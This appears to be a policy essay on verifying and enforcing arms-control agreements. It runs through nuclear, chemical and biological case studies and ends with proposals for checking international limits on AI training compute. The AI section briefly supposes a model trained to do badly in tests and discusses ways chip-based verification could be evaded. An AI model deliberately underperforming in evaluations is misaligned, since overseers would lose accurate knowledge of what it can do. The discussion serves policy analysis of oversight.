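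The first strong evidence that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues interviewed victims' families and mapped where each victim had been. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), they reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone stretching downwind from a military laboratory. Livestock had died further along the same line. By then President Yeltsin had acknowledged that the military was responsible.

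In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Under British and American pressure, the Soviet government let experts from both countries into four sites in January 1991. Their hosts obstructed them, but they saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research, including a chamber for explosive tests. If Pasechnik had not told them where to look and what to look for, they might have accepted the explanation that the sites did medical research.

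Secrecy on this scale suggests that insiders can't be relied on to reveal violations. If the programme employed 30,000 people on average, about 480,000 person-years of work passed between 1973 and the first senior defection. At the same rate, a programme with 200 workers would be expected to run for 2,400 years before a senior defection. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single defection, most workers knew little, and people in a freer country would find it easier to talk. Even so, a defection from a small laboratory seems too unlikely to count on.

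### The failed biological protocol

In September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites. The arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. Russian officials toured Pfizer plants in the United States, which helped turn American drug companies against inspections.

In 1995, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) began negotiating a legally binding protocol. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare laboratories and factories of particular concern. A new organisation would have visited some of these sites and investigated suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats, would expose military and commercial secrets, and could weaken export controls.

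The first objection was serious because the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and its operator can clean it before inspectors arrive. A Pentagon agency had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, to learn how easily a terrorist or hostile state could do the same, though it produced only harmless bacteria. When the *New York Times* revealed this and other secret projects in September 2001, some critics of the American decision saw another motive for it, since declarations and visits would have drawn attention to such work. Supporters of the protocol answered the first objection by arguing that the protocol could make cheating harder without catching every violation. The episode illustrates the trade-off between transparency and security, but it does not establish which objection mattered most in Washington.

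The parties resumed talks on verification only in the present working group. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of its draft report by the end of August 2026, including most of the text on verification. That text sets out what a further group would discuss and would not itself create inspections. Delegations still disagreed about whether any resulting measures could be legally binding, a question the United States had raised. Iran and Russia had also objected to earlier drafts. Decisions require consensus, so any state can block the report. Governments had scheduled the last session for 7–11 December.

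### Controlling supplies instead

States that can't inspect a rival can try to deny it the equipment it needs. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies did this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its members, eventually 17 countries, agreed on lists of goods that none would sell to the Soviet bloc without the others' approval. The controls didn't require Moscow's consent and exposed no Soviet or Western secrets to inspectors. But each member had to police its own companies, which earned money from a forbidden sale and bore little of the danger.

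In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold a Leningrad shipyard four large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers very precisely. Kongsberg, an arms company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that controlled them. CoCom's rules forbade the sale, so the export papers described simpler machines. The first machines arrived around the end of 1982, and the allies learned of them three years later, when Kazuo Kumagai, a former employee of a trading company involved in the deal, wrote to CoCom. Toshiba Machine denied the allegation, and Japanese officials at first accepted the denial. Japan did not prosecute until 1987, after pressure from Washington and an investigation in Norway.

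The sale was worth about 17 million dollars, and American officials said it would make Soviet submarines much harder to hear. The sale's effect is uncertain because some of these submarines had become quieter before the machines arrived. Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, which made later violations more costly but could not undo the sale.

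Export controls depend on a few suppliers making the equipment and on their governments checking what exporters tell them. Exporting countries coordinate their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which extended these rules to many dual-use goods in 1992, after inspectors learned how much Iraq's nuclear programme had bought abroad.

Trade records can also help inspectors. In the mid-1990s, UNSCOM learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have needed. Faced with these figures, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological weapons agents. It revealed much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the next month. Material accounting can therefore help in biology, but it worked here because Iraq bought in bulk from foreign companies and inspectors could compare the companies'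 records with what they found in the country.

### The three regimes compared

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Nuclear material at declared sites | Declared weapons, and output of listed chemicals above set amounts | Nothing |
| Where they may look | Declared sites, and others under the Additional Protocol | Declared sites, and any site if a member requests it | Nowhere |
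| A major gap | Iraq's calutrons, until 1991 | Novichok agents, which were on no list until 2020 | The Soviet programme, for most of the 1970s and 1980s |
| How it came to light | A defector, then unrestricted inspections after a war | A chemist's disclosure, then a poisoning | An accident, then a defector |

The best-supported conclusion is that accurate records at declared sites are weak evidence that a state has no secret programme. To find one, inspectors need the right to search undeclared sites, information about where to look, and someone willing to order the search. Inspectors in Iraq had all three in 1991, and within a few months they found a secret programme that years of routine visits had missed. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) provides the right to search undeclared sites, but a government has to request the search.

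Inspectors can expose violations, as insiders and accidents do. In 1992 they discovered, from samples taken at a declared plant, that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. The last row of the table lists only gaps that routine inspection failed to close, so it omits violations that inspectors deterred.

It is less certain that the lack of inspectors led the Soviet Union to cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). A government willing to run such a large illegal programme might have refused to sign a treaty with inspections, or hidden the work at military sites. Biological weapons are also easier to conceal than nuclear ones, whatever the treaty provides. Most parties to the BWC seem to have complied without inspections. CBW Events gives the treaty much of the credit for biological weapons not spreading as widely as many had feared. But their unreliability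 on the battlefield may explain as much, and three regimes are too few to separate these causes.

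## What happens after a violation is found

By January 1961, American and Soviet diplomats had spent more than two years arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests. In *After Detection*, the American strategist Fred Iklé (1961) asked what either government would do if it caught the other testing in secret. He argued that inspection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

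To respond effectively to a violation they have detected, the other parties have to attribute it to a state, agree that it breaks the agreement, be willing to respond, and be able to undo the violator's gain. Suppose they have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation and an 80 per cent chance of completing each of these four steps. The violator then faces a 37 per cent chance of an effective response, just above the one-in-three chance needed to deter cheating in the enrichment game. If the chance of completing each of the four steps is 70 per cent, the total drops to 22 per cent. Even perfect detection would raise it only to 24 per cent, so better inspection could not deter cheating in that situation.

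Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, considered four kinds of reaction to a violation: protest from world opinion, political measures by the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, he expected little from world opinion because the public soon forgets. He also doubted that restoring the earlier military situation would deter much, because a country that expected only that response would gain if its violation succeeded and be no worse off if it failed.

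Iklé's worry follows from the payoffs. If a violator would get 4 from undetected cheating (T), 1.2 from the agreement (C) and 1 from an open race (R), a return to the race leaves it only 0.2 worse off than the agreement. To deter it, the other side would need a 93 per cent chance of an effective response. A harsher response that left the violator with −1 would lower the figure to 56 per cent. But the state that punishes has to pay for extra weapons and risk a more dangerous competition, which Iklé called a "double sacrifice".

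### What treaty law permits

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out when one party's violation frees the others from their obligations. The violation must be a material breach, meaning that a state either repudiates the treaty in a way the convention does not allow or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. A secret force of banned missiles would qualify, but a late report rarely would. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

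Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one state materially breaches a treaty between two states, the other may suspend or end it, in whole or in part. In a treaty with more parties, the innocent parties can do this by unanimous agreement. A state that the breach especially affects can also suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. This option is little help with a weapons ban, because a state cannot suspend the ban toward the violator alone. The convention therefore lets any innocent party suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position.

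These rules permit a response but do not require one. A state normally must give three months' notice, and unless both sides accept a court's jurisdiction, each decides for itself whether a material breach has occurred. The legal remedy may also be useless. Roberts points out that the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and that Russia's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention would not lead it to rebuild them.

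### Why a threat to punish may be empty

Sanctions reduce the trade of the states that impose them, and military action can start a war, so each injured state would rather another one acted. Suppose that any one of them can stop a violation alone, that each gains 5 if it is stopped, and that a state loses 3 by acting. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In its symmetric equilibrium, where each state is equally likely to act, two injured states both hold back 36 per cent of the time. With ten injured states, the chance that nobody acts rises to 57 per cent.

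Governments can discuss who will respond to a violation, and some have more at stake than others, so one may be willing to act first. But this also leaves many states with little reason to help. In 2001, Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the NPT had shown little interest in North Korea's violations, while East Asian states had shown little interest in Iraq's.

Governments also protect useful partners. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army. The American defence secretary, Harold Brown, said his government still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being", as Hal Brands recounts in Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). Pakistan had not signed the NPT, so it was not violating the treaty, but an equally useful treaty member might expect similar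 treatment. The United States has not always been so lenient with its friends. Besides South Korea and Taiwan, Bell et al. (2023) list West Germany and Sweden among the states it coerced or persuaded to give up nuclear programmes.

### Evidence that governments keep to themselves

A government that detects a violation may be unable to prove it in public without revealing how it found out. If it publishes an intercepted call, the other side will stop using that telephone. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that the fear of losing sources in this way often stops states from revealing violations they would like to expose. An international organisation can help if it can receive intelligence in confidence, check it and act on it without identifying the source.

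In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) regards sharing intelligence with inspectorates as critical to verification but warns that it creates risks for both sides. An intelligence agency may lose a source, and an inspectorate that depends on a few governments for information may appear to serve them.

Accusations without published evidence are easy to reject. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration failed to convince many of its allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using toxins called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. Roberts thinks this failure made allies doubt later American claims, although he adds that allies can find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in the punishment.

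A government may also hide another state's violation to protect the agreement. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, model an enforcer that knows about a violation and a third state that does not. If the enforcer exposes the violation but cannot reverse it, the third state may conclude that cheating is common and carries little stigma, or may feel threatened and build the weapon itself. Suppose exposure either makes the violator give up its programme, which gains the enforcer 4, or fails and leads the third state to start a programme too, which loses the enforcer 2. Exposure is then worthwhile only if the chance of reversal is above one in three.

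Carnegie and Carson studied declassified American documents on nuclear proliferation and found, as they had expected, that officials shared what they knew when they thought they could reverse a programme, and obscured it when they thought the programme was irreversible and would provoke others. States that learn of frequent concealment have less reason to believe that anyone is enforcing the rules. Concealment also keeps some of the violations that nobody could stop out of the public record.

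### Great powers acting together

Coe and Vaynman argued in a 2015 article that the NPT works because the United States and the Soviet Union overcame some of these problems. Most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and would forgo nuclear weapons if they expected others to do the same. A few wanted the bomb regardless, and the superpowers coerced them. The treaty needed both voluntary restraint and coercion, because coercing dozens of states would have been too burdensome, while a few unpunished proliferators could have led their neighbours to follow.

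The superpowers had to act together partly to share the burden of coercing other states. If coercing one state imposes a burden of 2 and each superpower gains 10 from keeping the weapon from spreading, one acting alone can coerce five states before the burden exceeds the benefit, while two that split the burden equally can coerce ten. Each also needed to know that the other would not take advantage of its restraint, for instance by helping its own allies to arm.

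Coe and Vaynman trace this superpower cooperation to the trouble that France and China caused their respective allies after they acquired nuclear weapons. In Maddux's forum, the historian Leopoldo Nuti thinks the Soviet Union cared more about keeping nuclear weapons from West Germany, and that both superpowers wanted stability once each could destroy the other. On either account, enforcement depended on a shared interest that could disappear. Petrovics (2026) argues in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* that competition among the United States, Russia and China is now eroding it.

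### The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–1989

The Soviet Union began building a radar near Krasnoyarsk in the late 1970s, and American satellites found it in mid-1983. Moscow claimed that it was for tracking objects in space, which the ABM Treaty allowed, but the radar's location and direction suited missile warning much better. In January 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that the radar almost certainly violated the treaty.

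The United States stayed in the treaty but warned in 1988 that it might declare a material breach, and said that it would not conclude the START agreement on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union corrected the violation. The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar in September 1989, and its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the following month that the country had broken the treaty.

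The United States could wait because the radar was unfinished, and one radar could not protect a country without a large force of interceptor missiles. The delay therefore used up little of the time available to respond. It is harder to tell how much American pressure achieved, because by 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev had other reasons to want better relations with the West.

### North Korea from 1992

North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material in May 1992. Within months, inspectors' samples contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated. In February 1993, the agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste, and showed its board American satellite photographs of them. The United States accepted some risk to its secrets by sharing the photographs, which gave the board evidence it could examine.

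North Korea refused and announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. The board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council, so the parties took less than a year to agree that there was a violation. Responding was harder because China opposed sanctions and North Korea could have answered an air strike on its Yongbyon reactor by shelling Seoul, which is within range of its artillery.

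In October 1994, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme, and the United States and its partners would supply fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapon material. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, said the threat of sanctions helped bring North Korea to the deal.

The plutonium freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002, the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme, and the framework collapsed within months. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The response delayed the bomb but did not prevent it. Japan and South Korea stayed in the treaty, but they also had American protection, so their restraint does not show that the treaty alone held them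 back.

### Russia's 9M729 missile and the INF Treaty

The United States says Russia began flight-testing the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, in the late 2000s. It says Russia first flew the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, the shortest range the INF Treaty banned, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Together, the tests showed that the missile could be launched from a mobile launcher and fly a banned distance, though either test might have looked legal alone. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so the United States relied on its own intelligence.

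American officials raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014, but they did not publicly name the missile until late 2017. Until then, Russia could deny knowing which missile they meant. It later acknowledged the 9M729 but said its range was only 480 km. In January 2019, Russian officers showed foreign military attachés a launch canister, which proved little because range also depends on the missile's fuel and engine.

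Russia had begun to deploy the missile by early 2017. In December 2018, the United States declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply, and NATO backed the charge. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left on 2 August. Sixteen days later, it tested a ground-launched missile with a range above 500 km. The withdrawal was a restorative response in Iklé's sense, because it freed the United States to match Russia's missile but did not remove it.

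### Syria's chemical weapons after 2013

A sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria. Under an American-Russian plan, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that autumn and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, nearly all of which had left the country by June 2014. But Syria secretly kept some weapons, and attacks with chlorine, a common industrial chemical, began in 2014.

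Investigators could soon establish that someone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but the OPCW's mission had no mandate to say who. In 2015, the Security Council created a joint body to attribute attacks. It blamed the Syrian government for several, including a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. Russia then vetoed the extension of the body's mandate. In June 2018, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to give the OPCW the power to attribute attacks in Syria. Russia could not veto that decision because the parties decide by a two-thirds majority.

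The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, without waiting for these bodies. The strike did not stop all further chemical attacks. A year later, after an attack on the town of Douma, the United States struck again with Britain and France. In 2021, the parties suspended Syria's voting rights, which did the government little harm. Syria began to cooperate fully only after Assad fell in December 2024.

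### Iran from the 2015 deal to the present

Under the July 2015 deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of it, in return for relief from sanctions. The deal also included an unusual penalty, known as snapback. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions, but not to block them.

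The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with the deal's limits. Iran stayed within them for another year, then began openly exceeding them in mid-2019, which it described as a response to the American breach. In February 2026, its foreign minister was still saying that the withdrawal had "dealt a profound blow to trust", according to The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026). Iran's early steps may have been a response in kind, but it later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, far beyond what its power reactor needed.

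The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had given up that right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Russia and China refused to recognise them. Iran also rejects them, and argued in a letter of 2 December 2026 that the resolution behind the deal had expired on 18 October 2025 with all its measures (Tehran Times, *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*). Snapback had avoided a veto, but it could not make Russia and China enforce the sanctions. According to Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, the committee responsible for overseeing the sanctions was not functioning a year later.

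The IAEA was investigating uranium traces at undeclared sites where it believed Iran had worked before 2004. On 12 June 2025, its board found Iran in non-compliance (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks. On 9 September 2026, the board reported Iran to the Security Council over the traces (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). It was the first such referral in 20 years. China and Russia objected, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*.

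The strikes of 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites, and Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Before the attacks it had about 440 kg enriched to 60 per cent (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*), which contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. By December 2026 the IAEA had been unable to check this material for about 18 months, compared with a traditional timeliness goal of one month.

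The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says the agency cannot demand inspections while it refuses to condemn the attacks. Iran also claims that its enemies would use the inspectors' findings to choose targets. Military action reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium but gave it both a reason and an excuse to keep inspectors away from what remained.

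### The cases compared

Iran has two rows in the table below because it hid its earlier nuclear work but announced that it was exceeding the limits of the 2015 deal.

| Violation | From violation to detection | From detection to main response | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 4 years | About 5 years | The United States withheld START | Soviet Union dismantled the radar |
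| North Korea's false declaration | Months | About 2 years | Threat of sanctions, then aid for a freeze | Freeze until 2002; nuclear test in 2006 |
| 9M729 missile | About 5 years | Nearly 6 years | The United States left the INF Treaty | Russia kept the missile |
| Syria's sarin attack, April 2017 | Hours | 3 days | Missile strike | Further chemical attacks |
| Iran's enrichment above the 2015 limits | None; Iran announced it | About 6 years | UN sanctions; Israeli and American strikes | Plants wrecked; inspectors shut out |
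| Iran's work at undeclared sites | At least 15 years | About 6 years | Finding of non-compliance, then referral | Unresolved |

In every row but the last, the response took longer than detection. An agreement that allows time only for finding a violation may therefore leave too little time to undo it. Speed alone was not enough, since the quickest response failed to stop chemical attacks in Syria, while the slow response to the radar ended with its removal. These are well-known disputes with stubborn governments, so they are weak evidence of how often quieter violations end after a private complaint.

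### The end of New START

New START's inspections stopped almost six years before the treaty expired. The treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. In some of these, inspectors chose a deployed missile and counted its warheads, which satellites cannot do. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, although the text contains no right to suspend.

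The United States called the suspension legally invalid but did not leave the treaty. It stopped sending Russia its data and most notifications, and offered to resume if Russia did. This response mirrored Russia's breach of the inspection and reporting rules but kept the limits on weapons in place. Early in 2025, American officials judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but they could not be sure without inspections.

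When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, both sides therefore lost a right to inspect that neither had been able to use since 2020. The expiry also ended their promises not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national technical means, or hide treaty-limited weapons from them. Each government can still count silos and submarines from space, but it has to estimate how many warheads the missiles carry, and the other side is now free to make counting harder.

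### Whether governments overlook violations to save the process

Sceptics of arms control see such cases as part of a long history of tolerating violations. Dodge (2026) argues in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that the United States follows its treaties to the letter while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient. In the foreword, Keith Payne argues that officials who expect negotiations to improve relations avoid accusing the other side or acting on its violations because they want to protect the process. Senator Malcolm Wallop complained during the Cold War that debates over Soviet violations had turned to legal trivia and neglected the condition of American forces after two decades of arms control.

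Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, reply that agreements often survive cheating and remain useful. The Krasnoyarsk radar did not end the ABM Treaty or prevent the INF Treaty, which the superpowers signed while the radar still stood. Syria's attacks did not lead to widespread chemical warfare elsewhere. The Open Skies Treaty let its members photograph each other's territory from the air. In 2014 it gave the United States information about Russian forces near Ukraine, even though Russia was violating parts of the treaty. Washington could show those photographs to its allies without exposing its spy satellites.

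An agreement can survive even if nobody enforces it, so survival alone does not answer the sceptics. Their case is stronger when they argue that violators rarely return to compliance. By 2001, Roberts could find few that had done so without a change of regime, and in Syria, too, compliance has since improved only after the government fell. But recent US conduct does not fit well with the claim that Washington is reluctant to abandon the process. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 without accusing Russia of a breach, the Iran deal in 2018 while Iran was within the limits, the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020.

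A state can have good reason to tolerate a violation. Suppose an agreement is worth 3 to state A when both sides comply, 2 when state B cheats a little, and 1 if it collapses. A does better to stay in despite a little cheating, but B knows this and may cheat more and more until A gains hardly anything from staying. To stop B without wrecking the agreement, A needs something else that B wants. The United States had this when it refused to sign START until the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, which violated the ABM Treaty.

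## How a limit on large-scale computing could be checked

No group of states has yet agreed to limit the computing used to develop AI, so there is no record of violations and responses to study. Evidence on how inspectors could check such a limit comes from engineering proposals, and nobody has tested most of them against a state determined to cheat.

### What a limit would cover

An AI model is a large set of numbers called weights. During a training run, chips adjust the weights until the model performs well. The size of the run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, the chips carry out. The largest runs in 2024 used about 10²⁵ FLOP, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024).

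An agreement could limit how many chips a state has, how large its data centres are, how much computing a training run may use, or what people do with finished models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling on training runs. The highest ceiling, 10²⁷ FLOP, is a thousand times the lowest, 10²⁴ FLOP.

These ceilings use the size of a training run as a rough guide to danger. Scher and Thiergart (2024) adopt this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* because researchers cannot yet say which future models will be dangerous. A large run may be harmless, and a smaller run or further training of an existing model may still produce a dangerous model.

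Limits on the use of finished models are harder to check, because inspectors would have to know where every copy is and what it is being used for. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising method is to keep the weights in a few closely guarded data centres. That comes too late for models whose developers have already published the weights, because anyone with a copy can keep using them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to ban superintelligent AI, says in its sample treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

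### Why compute is easier to count than software

Developers need chips, data and algorithms to train a model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but chips are physical objects that take up space and use electricity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that governments can measure computing power and deny it to others, and that few companies supply it. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits.

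The H100, an Nvidia chip that can carry out up to 990 trillion operations a second, is a common unit of computing capacity. A data centre with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts. If the chips average 40 per cent of their top speed, they can complete a run of 10²⁵ operations (FLOP) in about a month.

According to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI, a research group, companies had made about 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch has used permits, company documents and satellite images to study the largest and most visible data centres. The sites it has identified hold about 15 per cent of these chips, or roughly 3 million.

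### Finding the chips

If a state admits inspectors, they can count its chips with existing methods. The state declares its data centres and lists the chips in each one by serial number. Inspectors check a random sample, and cameras then record anyone who moves chips. If a site declares 50,000 chips and inspectors look for 300 of them, they have a 95 per cent chance of noticing if 1 per cent are missing, but only a 26 per cent chance if 0.1 per cent are missing.

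Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 km away. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. This reveals less than a visit, but it fails if someone extracts the key. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a powerful state. They suggest sealing a small security processor in with each chip, which would be quicker than designing new AI chips.

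Neither method finds chips that nobody declared. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. To find existing chips, they would need other sources. Wasil and colleagues list several that a government can use without the suspected state's permission, including satellite images, electricity data, customs records and whistleblowers.

Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in a month. The untraced chips are probably spread across many owners and places, but a first inventory could still miss enough of them to matter.

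### Showing that declared chips are not doing a forbidden run

Inspectors can check the power supply to confirm that a data centre is switched off, but the owner cannot use it while it is off. If the chips stay on, inspectors could read the code running on them. This needs no new technology, but it exposes some of the owner's most valuable secrets.

Inspectors could check a limit on training without seeing any code if the links between groups of chips were kept slow. Chips could communicate freely within groups of, say, 128, and inspectors would check the cables and install cameras. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange updates to its weights, whereas chips that answer users' questions need to pass on little more than text. For a model with 100 billion weights of 2 bytes each, a full set of updates is 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a link of 1 gigabit per second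 takes about 27 minutes, and training needs many thousands of such exchanges. But slow links would also hinder permitted work with images and video, and they would be less of an obstacle to training if developers learned to train models with fewer exchanges.

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The operator saves the weights at regular points, along with the data and settings. Inspectors choose some of the stretches between these points at random, repeat them in a data centre that both sides trust, and see whether they get the same weights. If a run has 1,000 stretches and the operator has falsified a tenth of them, repeating 30 gives a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one. This takes about 3 per cent of the original computing, but the two sides would first have to build a data centre that neither could use to spy on the other.

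An operator can also log every job to show that too little computing time is left for a forbidden run. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent of top speed carry out about 3×10²⁵ FLOP. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, the operator has to account for about 97 per cent of this total. But chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ FLOP in theory may take 1.5×10²⁵ in practice. An honest operator could account for well under 97 per cent, and inspectors would have to decide how large a gap to accept.

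### Showing that a test used the right model

An agreement might allow a model into wide use only if tests show that it cannot, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon. The developer will want to keep the model's weights secret, and the testers will want to keep their questions secret because a developer who knew them could train the model to pass. Both sides also need to know that the model being tested is the one people will use.

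Some chips can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that neither side can read. The chip calculates a hash of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and signs the hash with its own secret key. If the tested model's hash matches the hash of the model in use, the models are the same. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, Nvidia's version worked on only one chip at a time, and the company had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks.

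Testing the right model can still give misleading results, because testers may fail to bring out everything the model can do, or the developer may have trained it to do badly in tests. Scher and Thiergart therefore regard confirming that the right model is being tested as a fairly narrow engineering problem, and developing the science of testing as one that will take much longer.

The table gives their November 2024 estimates of how long each method would take to develop. The times run from the start of serious work, so they are not forecasts of when a method will be ready.

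| Method | Access inspectors need | Development time | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Entry to every declared site | Under 1 year | Frequent visits |
| Chips that report their location | An internet link to each chip | 2–4 years | Possibly new chips |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Entry and cameras, no code | Under 1 year | Hinders some permitted work |
| Repeating parts of training runs | Full records, held in confidence | 1–5 years | A jointly trusted data centre |
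| Matching the tested model to the one in use | Protected areas on the chips | 1–4 years | Possibly new chips |

Experts agree much less about the financial cost. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts' estimates for checks built into hardware start at tens of millions of dollars and two years of work. The most pessimistic experts think such checks between rival states are impossible.

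### Six layers of checks

No single method covers both the chips a state declares and those it hides. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, each relying on different equipment and people. The proposals apply to computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months.

| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
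| Security features in AI chips | Record what each chip does, for confidential analysis | Each side must trust the chip's makers |
| Network taps | Copy data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Measure power use and compare it with declared work | The analysis still has unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Protect and reward staff who report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
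| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies in what people say | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Collects information without the other side's help | Hard for third parties to check |

The layers back each other up because a failure in one need not affect the others. If a manufacturer had secretly weakened a chip's security features, a network tap made elsewhere could still reveal undeclared work. If the tap missed something, the sensors could still measure the electricity the chips used. None of these devices can find a data centre that inspectors do not know about, but an employee or an intelligence agency might.

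Suppose that each layer has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation and that the layers fail independently. The chance that at least one layer exposes it would be 88 per cent with all six, and 66 per cent with only the three that rely on people, which states could set up soonest. Both chances are well above the one-in-three chance needed to deter cheating in the enrichment game. But the layers may not be fully independent, because a government that keeps a project to a handful of loyal staff makes whistleblowing, interviews and spying all less effective.

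More layers also produce more false alarms. If each of the six layers gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of years, at least one will do so in about a quarter of years. Inspectors would need to check an alarm from one layer against the others before accusing anyone.

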